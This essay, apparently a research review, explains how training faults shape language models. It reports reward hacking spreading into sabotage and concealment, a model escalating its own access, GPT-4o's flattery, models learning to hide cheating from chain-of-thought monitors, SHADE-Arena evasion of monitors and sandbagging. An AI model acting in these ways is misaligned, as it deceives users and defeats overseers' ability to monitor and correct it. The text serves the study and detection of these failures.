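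The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about harmful aims and how to hide them. When the researchers had it work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as a normal model's. None of the programming tasks had rewarded it for deception or sabotage.

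Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it acted on its own, such as programming. Three remedies worked better, including preventing the cheating, for example by penalizing it, and using a wider variety of situations in the safety training.

The third was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The instructions cannot change what the cheats do, so the spread from cheating to other misconduct must depend partly on what cheating implies about the model's intentions. This fits what Betley et al. found when users gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code.

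The setup differs from ordinary training in ways that probably enlarged the effect. The researchers supplied the cheats, chose tasks where the cheats would work, and let the model cheat on nearly every task. A developer would normally try to fix such tasks, and a model that cheated on 1% of its tasks would also get a lot of training in honest work. The experiment shows that cheating can cause wider misconduct under these conditions, but it does not show how much cheating is needed.

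The ordinary training run of Claude Mythos Preview provides weaker evidence that points in a similar direction. Anthropic offered the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (2026). In an April 2026 risk report on the model, Anthropic says that it found and fixed many faulty tasks before training but missed others, and that some reward hacking occurred during training. In use, the model sometimes took excessive measures to finish difficult tasks, such as escalating its own access when blocked. In rare cases, early versions appeared to cover up what they had done.

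Anthropic thinks successful reward hacks may have contributed to this behaviour, but attributes it mainly to accidental generalization from training that looked harmless. The company saw no sign of unexpected, consistent goals, so the behaviour was much narrower than in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. One reason could be that Anthropic also used inoculation prompting in this run, as a backup.

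The company then added training tasks that penalized such excesses. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, because that reward might teach a model to take the same measures less visibly. In a later statement about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### A changed reward mix in GPT-4o

A reward can also start to favour bad answers when developers change how they combine several reasonable signals. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

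In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. If they count for 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more probable, so at 40% the model moves steadily towards flattery, even though the scores have barely changed.

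OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data at the same time, among other things. It thought each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they might have caused the problem. OpenAI made this diagnosis after the event and did not publish a comparison in which it removed the changes one at a time.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. The trial was also poorly suited to catching it, because users who rate flattering answers highly will do so in a trial too.

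### Rewards that depended on the chain of thought

When a reward depends only on a model's final answer, the model gains nothing by hiding its reasoning. Suppose two attempts both cheat, but only one mentions the cheat in its chain of thought. A grader that sees only the answers scores them the same, while one that also sees the reasoning may reject only the attempt that mentions the cheat. Training then makes silent cheating more common than open cheating.

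In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) deliberately produced this effect by penalizing a coding model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model cheated less at first, but with further training it learned to cheat without revealing the intention, so a monitor reading its chain of thought no longer caught it.

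Anthropic tries to avoid this kind of training, but in April 2026 it reported that a technical error had given the program that calculated rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, the reasoning also reached reward models that predict human preferences. The error affected office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

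Baker and colleagues' penalty punished honest reasoning, but the program may not have, even though it had access to the reasoning. Some of the rewards may not have depended on the extra text. Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had changed the models' reasoning, but thought it plausible that Mythos Preview had become better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

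The company's measurements gave mixed results:

- To check for hidden codes in the reasoning, researchers replaced the model's chain of thought on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was not using the exact wording to carry information that a reader would miss.
- In SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and instructions for a secret, harmful side task, and has to complete both without alerting a monitor. In runs with long chains of thought, the success rate was about 3.8%, while earlier models had managed almost none.
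- On a similar private test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the settings.
- In long conversations designed to extract a secret password, Mythos Preview kept the secret less well than Opus 4.6.

None of these tests can isolate the effect of the error, because Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.6 in many ways and both models were exposed to the error. Isolating it would require a copy of Mythos Preview trained without the error. The side-task tests may also underestimate the model, because they put the secret in its instructions, which could make the secret harder to avoid mentioning. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview might be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but that this ability was still low. Anthropic was moderately confident that its monitoring would work in most situations.

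By August, Anthropic had revised its estimates of the share of episodes that exposed the chain of thought and went into training. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the new figures as 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The estimate for Mythos Preview was lower than in April, but more models turned out to be affected. Anthropic also admitted that it had repeatedly thought the problem was almost solved and then found new sources of exposure. A news item on Webull adds that the 2.7% figure is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to keep the share below 0.1%.

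According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that exposure substantially reduced how well people can monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, citing the SHADE-Arena result. It found no evidence that the reasoning had become more misleading. This conclusion is firmer than April's, though the SHADE-Arena result still has the same possible explanations. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

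The sharpest criticism came from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Redwood Research cites two earlier cases. In Opus 4.6, a separate error had exposed the model's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood Research argues that the first technical error should have led Anthropic to change its procedures, and estimates that a few hours of checking would have revealed the larger one. It also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on readable reasoning, so the company may be more careful with safety measures it considers more important.

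The harm to the models themselves is less clear. The Redwood author suspects that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that these accidents are the main cause. Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the visible answer, so rewards for a good answer could also shape their private reasoning. Each new Claude model also starts by imitating the reasoning of earlier ones and could inherit their habits. Anthropic describes both possibilities and says that some of the earliest of these models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If these explanations are right, hiding the chain of thought from the reward program would not be enough to keep models reasoning openly.

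Anthropic handled another training error differently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were trained on examples in which the model had already misbehaved and then had to report it. Only the report should have counted towards the loss, but a bug made the misbehaviour count too, so the model learned to imitate it, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted by thezvi. Partway through training, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue harmful answers that someone else had started. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty examples.

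### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model goes back and forth between two answers to the same problem. In the published example, the model had to find the area S of a triangle. It worked out that −S/2 = −12, so S is 24, but its chain of thought kept switching between 24 and 48, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident". The final solution correctly derived 24 and then gave the answer as 48.

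The right answer was 24, but the training program had rewarded 48 more highly. Anthropic says it often saw answer thrashing on problems where the answer used for marking was wrong. It suggests that the wrong rewards created a conflict between an answer the model had memorized and its reasoning. Thrashing may also have other causes, and the system card doesn't include figures for how many cases involved a wrong mark or how many wrongly marked problems led to thrashing.

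Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity and traced the answer 48 to a pattern associated with saying "48", which was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second method, which translates a model's internal signals into words, produced a description of the problem as a classic whose standard answer is 48. These results are good evidence that the model had memorized the wrong answer to this problem, but they come from one transcript, and the system card reports no experiment in which researchers corrected the mark and retrained the model.

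Some of the model's remarks sound distressed, and Anthropic discusses the behaviour in a chapter on the model's welfare, though it says it does not know whether the idea of welfare applies. Activity patterns associated with panic and frustration appeared in some of these episodes. The panic pattern was active in roughly 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, but this is not the rate of answer thrashing, because the pattern also appeared in many long chains of thought that showed no distress. The frustration pattern appeared when the model was simply stuck, as when its attempt at a difficult integral kept returning to the starting point.

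In the triangle problem, the wrong reward taught the model a false answer without removing its ability to find the right one. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed wavering in ordinary trial use and does not expect it to be common outside training. That would make sense if the model memorized answers to particular training problems, which users are unlikely to ask about.

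## Detecting damage and tracing its cause

What an investigator can learn about a fault depends mostly on whether they can see the running job, the data and rewards, or only the finished model. If the loss jumps during training, engineers can stop the job, read its logs and rerun the same steps. Someone who has only downloaded the model can't do this, and may notice only that it is unusually bad at arithmetic.

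### Watching the loss and the gradient

The check that needs the least extra computation is to watch the loss and the length of the gradient, which the training program calculates anyway, and raise an alarm when either jumps well above its recent values. This catches large, sudden faults but misses most others. Zheng and colleagues, who study training at ByteDance, deliberately changed values during training runs. Watching the loss caught 16% of these faults, on average 127 steps late, and watching the gradient caught 17%, on average 109 steps late. When they changed a tenth of the values by 1% or 10%, the loss differed from normal by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

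A jump in the loss also has many possible causes. Attention scores can help distinguish noisy data from a high learning rate, but a hardware fault needs a different test. ByteDance's engineers once started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in some runs but not others, and at different steps. A bug in the program would normally show up at the same step every time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, and a faulty chip turned out to be the cause. The K2-Horizon run spiked at step 199,538 in five of six attempts, so by the same reasoning it probably did not have an intermittent hardware fault.

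### Replaying the calculation

Deterministic replay repeats the same training steps on other machines and compares the results bit by bit. This does not work in an ordinary training run, because the order of additions can vary and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, since each addition rounds back down, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. Zheng and colleagues therefore fix the order of every calculation and every message between machines. Fixing the order made training steps less than 0.01% slower and cut debugging time by 70%.

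The SDCHunter system runs when something looks wrong in training. It splits the machines in half, trains the model on each half from the same checkpoint with the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the values that pass from one stage of the network to the next. If the fingerprints differ, training a third copy of the model on spare machines can show which half is wrong. The job resumes within an hour, without the suspect machines. Engineers then replay the faulty step and compare every intermediate value with a healthy group's to find the first wrong value and the chip that produced it.

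Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on chips that they had confirmed to be faulty:

| Method | Faulty chips found |
|---|---|
| Standard hardware diagnostics | 30% |
| A general stress test (GPU-Burn) | 20% |
| A search for inputs likely to expose faults | 37.5% |
| Watching the loss and gradient | 25% |
| Checking the optimizer state against calculated limits | 50% |
| SDCHunter | 100% |

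The last figure may overstate how well SDCHunter detects faulty chips. All the percentages are consistent with a list of 40 chips, the number SDCHunter had found in production, so the list probably left out any chip it had missed. SDCHunter caught 91% of the faults that the researchers introduced, after three steps on average.

Replay starts only after somebody notices a problem. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a second ByteDance system, Aegis, which checks calculations while training continues. One of its checks uses a shortcut for adding up the rows of a matrix product. For example:

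(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second, 11 and 15, gives the same totals: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip returned 51 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 94 and the totals would disagree. Rounding also causes small disagreements, so Aegis calculates the sums in 32-bit precision and repeats a suspicious calculation before it reports a fault. Training programs often calculate the same values twice to save memory, so Aegis also checks that the two results match.

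During 35 million hours of chip time, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty chips and slowed training by 0.86%. At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as an undefined loss.

Standard tests missed most of the faulty hardware in both studies. Zheng and colleagues reported that they missed more than 60% of faulty chips, and in Lei and colleagues' study, the chip maker's diagnostics found only two of eight faulty machines. The second result is partly due to selection, because those eight machines had already passed strict stress tests before they entered the cluster. An earlier ByteDance study reported that such diagnostics find about 70% of faulty machines.

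Many faults appear only with particular inputs, and some appear extremely rarely. Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times on one faulty chip, with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Among Zheng and colleagues' chips, error rates ranged from one in every replay to one in 100 million replays. Chips also wear out. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared about a year later. Restarting can also hide a fault. One chip passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

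Aegis missed at least one faulty chip, whose errors occurred in a part of the calculation it did not check. It also flagged a bug in the training program that wrote to the wrong place in memory, so a mismatch does not always mean a faulty chip. Neither system can detect a wrong label or a wrong reward, because every working machine calculates the same result from it.

### Finding bad examples

Confident learning is a 2019 method for finding wrong labels. It trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" an average probability of 0.8 on pictures labelled "cat". The method then flags any picture with a different label if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.8. Each class has its own threshold because a classifier may be more confident on some classes than on others.

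Comparing labels with a classifier's predictions works for finding errors when they are scattered, because the classifier learns the right answer from the correct majority. If every husky in snow is labeled a wolf, the classifier learns that too, and its predictions match the wrong labels. The method can also flag a correct label on an unusual picture, so a person still has to check the flagged labels.

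Fine-tuning data for language models usually contain free text with no fixed set of classes. One recent way to screen such text uses persona vectors, which date from 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to calculate one. The researchers have a model answer the same questions under two descriptions, one that calls for a trait such as cruelty and one that calls for its opposite. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

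v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation with its opposite)

Researchers can use the vector v to steer a model or to screen training examples. To screen an example, a program measures how far the example's answer and the model's own answer to the same question each lie along v, then compares the two measurements. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this catches some harmful examples that content filters miss.

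*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples that moved the model's activations further along an "evil" direction led to more evil behaviour. Examples written in an evil character moved them much further than examples of incorrect advice. Measuring this movement is therefore better suited to finding malicious examples than incorrect ones, and would probably miss a polite answer that gives Norwegian customers the wrong refund time.

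### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

An investigator who already knows the unwanted behaviour can look for the training examples that push the weights towards it. Suppose the one-weight network has ten training examples with an input of 2. Nine have the correct target, 6, and one has 16. Training settles at a weight of 3.5, which gives an output of 7. At that weight, a step on a correct example would change the weight by −4η, and a step on the wrong one would change it by +36η. These ten changes cancel, and only the wrong example keeps the output above 6. Removing it and retraining would bring the weight back to 3.

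However, if all ten targets were 8, every push would be zero and no example would stand out. The method also takes much more computation in a large model, where the gradient for each example contains billions of numbers.

Removing examples one at a time can also mislead. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to teach a model a hidden response. Deleting any one of them would probably change very little, even though together they caused the effect.

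### Sampling what the reward program receives

A fault in the reward program can be easy to see for anybody who reads the program's input. Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random samples would probably have revealed the error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought. If a fault affects a share p of the episodes, the chance that n random samples include at least one case is

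1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the figure Anthropic first reported, a random sample of 100 episodes has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected episode. If the fault affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000 samples. The earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so a 100-episode audit would almost certainly have missed it.

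Knowing where a rare fault is likely to occur, or where it would do the most harm, helps auditors choose which episodes to sample. Most of the cases in Opus 4.6 came near the end of training. If a fault affected 0.01% of all episodes but occurred only in the last hundredth of the run, the rate there would be 1%, and a sample of 100 episodes from that part would have a 63% chance of including a case. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some audits on such influential parts of training.

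The calculation assumes that the samples come from every kind of task and that the reader recognizes the fault. The 8% error affected only certain kinds of task, so someone reading only programming tasks would have missed it. Redwood Research adds that the reader must know the chain of thought is supposed to be absent.

A program can run a related test on far more samples than a person could read. It picks an attempt at random, changes only the chain of thought and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the chain of thought is affecting it. A similar test could expose Egashira and colleagues' faulty verifier, which marks a wrong answer as right when "Certainly" is added to it, but only if someone thought to try that word.

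### Comparing a model with its relatives

An investigator without the training data can still compare a model with its earlier checkpoints or its base model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this by comparing activations in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they calculated an activation direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They then predicted how many of the model's answers would be misaligned, using a statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs with known results.

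They tested this on 468 checkpoints of four models with seven to nine billion weights, fine-tuned on three new data sets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met that definition.

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
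| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor takes little compute and can help decide which checkpoints need a full test, but it rarely gives advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before misbehaviour crossed the 6% threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. It also depends on earlier runs that resemble the new one. When Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor fitted to the smaller models to one with 14 billion weights, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it with runs of the larger model reduced the share it missed to 16.4%. It was unreliable for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and it does not identify what caused the change.

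Harmless fine-tuning moves the activations too. In one comparison, fine-tuning a Llama model on harmless answers moved its activations 72% as far as fine-tuning it on dangerous answers to the same questions, though the pattern across the seven traits differed. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model towards 24 traits and found that a direction shared by all the copies made up about half of each copy's movement. Even copies with opposite traits moved partly in the same direction. Movement along a single trait direction can therefore mean little more than that the model has been fine-tuned.

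Finding a trait direction in a model also provides little evidence of when damage occurred. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors, including one for evil, from the open model OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these vectors still steered the finished chat model. A failed search does not prove that a direction is missing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the usual procedure could not extract a direction from a model, the researchers could recover it by transferring one from a related fine-tuned model.

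An evaluator who cannot see a model's activations can compare its scores across many tasks. This may reveal a narrow loss that an average hides, as in the pruned image classifiers that failed on particular classes. It works less well when a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group trained models to hide abilities and another tried to identify those models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) explains that methods based on accuracy alone failed because the sandbagging models had the same pattern of scores as weaker models.

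### Weight noise and hidden abilities

A model that cannot do arithmetic may get the same test score as one that can but has learned to give wrong answers, which is called sandbagging. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed telling them apart by adding random noise to the weights. Noise normally lowers a model's score. But a sandbagging model needs some way to suppress its right answers, and if the noise disrupts that before it disrupts the skill itself, the score rises.

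The tester measures accuracy at several noise levels, usually with several random draws at each, and calculates

improvement ratio = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

If a model scores 30% without noise and 60% at its best noise level, the ratio of the best noisy score to the noise-free score is 2. Tice and colleagues found that noise considerably improved the scores of both models instructed to underperform and models fine-tuned to do so. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes an independent replication with a small Qwen model on school mathematics. The score rose with some random draws but not with others.

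Picking the highest of many scores also produces some apparent improvement by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at every noise level, and the tester measures it 20 times on separate samples of 100 questions. The best of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average, or 1.2 times the true accuracy, even though the model has no hidden ability. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the best noise level on one set of questions and measuring the improvement on another.

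The auditing-game researchers tried a version of the method on models trained to sandbag. Noise sometimes raised the score, but much less than in models that were only told to sandbag, where the ratio was typically about 2. They concluded that the method was unreliable. It also could not distinguish deliberate underperformance from a tester's failure to bring out the model's full ability, for example because of a poor prompt. A large improvement is good evidence that a capability exists, but it does not show why the model was not using it, and a lack of improvement does not show that the capability is missing.

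Fine-tuning on a few correct answers is another way to look for a hidden skill. A model that already has the skill should recover it much faster than one that must learn it.

### The identification problem

All the methods that use only behaviour share a difficulty. The argument goes as follows:

1. A failure is good evidence of one history only if other likely histories would seldom have produced the same failure.
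2. Faults during training and faults after it can produce the same failure.
3. Small differences between the failures can help only if the investigator has comparable models with known histories.
4. Investigators seldom have such models.
5. Behaviour alone therefore seldom shows whether a fault came during or after training.

The first premise is probabilistic. Suppose a pattern of errors appears in 60% of models damaged during training and in 40% of those damaged afterwards. If both kinds of damage were equally likely beforehand, seeing the pattern raises the probability that the damage happened during training from 50% to only 60%.

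The one-weight network supports the second premise. Its correct output is 6, but suppose that an investigator receives a copy that gives 4. Its weight must be 2, and at least four histories could have produced it:

| History | Training loss at the end | Last checkpoint | Output after retraining on correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped early | 4, still falling | Weight of 2 | 6 |
| Something keeps the weight from rising above 2 | 4, level | Weight of 2 | 4 |
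| Every target was 4 | 0 | Weight of 2 | 6 |
| Somebody lowered the finished weight from 3 | 0 | Weight of 3 | 6 |

The four networks have the same weights, so they behave identically on every input. No test of the finished network could tell the first, third and fourth histories apart.

A language model has far more behaviour to examine than this network does, which might make damage easier to trace. The verb networks failed differently depending on when the damage occurred. But Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith knew each network's history and had trained them all the same way. Someone with only one network's scores would not know what to compare them with. Measurements inside the network may help more. Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to study the effects of early blur, but they too had normal networks for comparison.

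Some behaviour reveals part of how it arose. If a model writes normally but always produces gibberish after a particular phrase, it almost certainly learned that response, because random damage is very unlikely to create one so precise. But the response alone does not show whether the model learned it in pretraining or in later fine-tuning.

### Evidence that separates the cases

The training curve shows whether the loss spiked and whether the model was still learning when the run ended. It is most useful for faults that disturb the loss. It doesn't show whether the targets were wrong from the beginning, and a published curve may leave out problems that the developers removed by rewinding the run, as K2-Horizon's final curve left out most of its spikes.

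Investigators can use saved checkpoints to find when a fault began. If the last checkpoint of the run works but the released model fails, the fault arose after training, perhaps when engineers rounded the weights. If the last checkpoint also fails, the investigator can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten tests, provided the failure persists once it appears. The investigator can then resume training from just before the change and vary one thing at a time. If the failure returns on healthy chips with the same data, hardware probably didn't cause it. If it then disappears when only the suspect examples are removed, they are the likely cause. These comparisons need several runs or a deterministic setup, because ordinary runs also differ by chance.

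Retraining a damaged model helps show whether the damage only delayed learning or left a lasting deficit. An undamaged model needs the same retraining for comparison, because retraining can also do harm, as it did when Llama 3 was retrained on ordinary web text. Whether a model recovers also depends on the retraining settings. An investigator would have called the damage to Pawlak's image classifiers permanent without trying to restart the learning rate.
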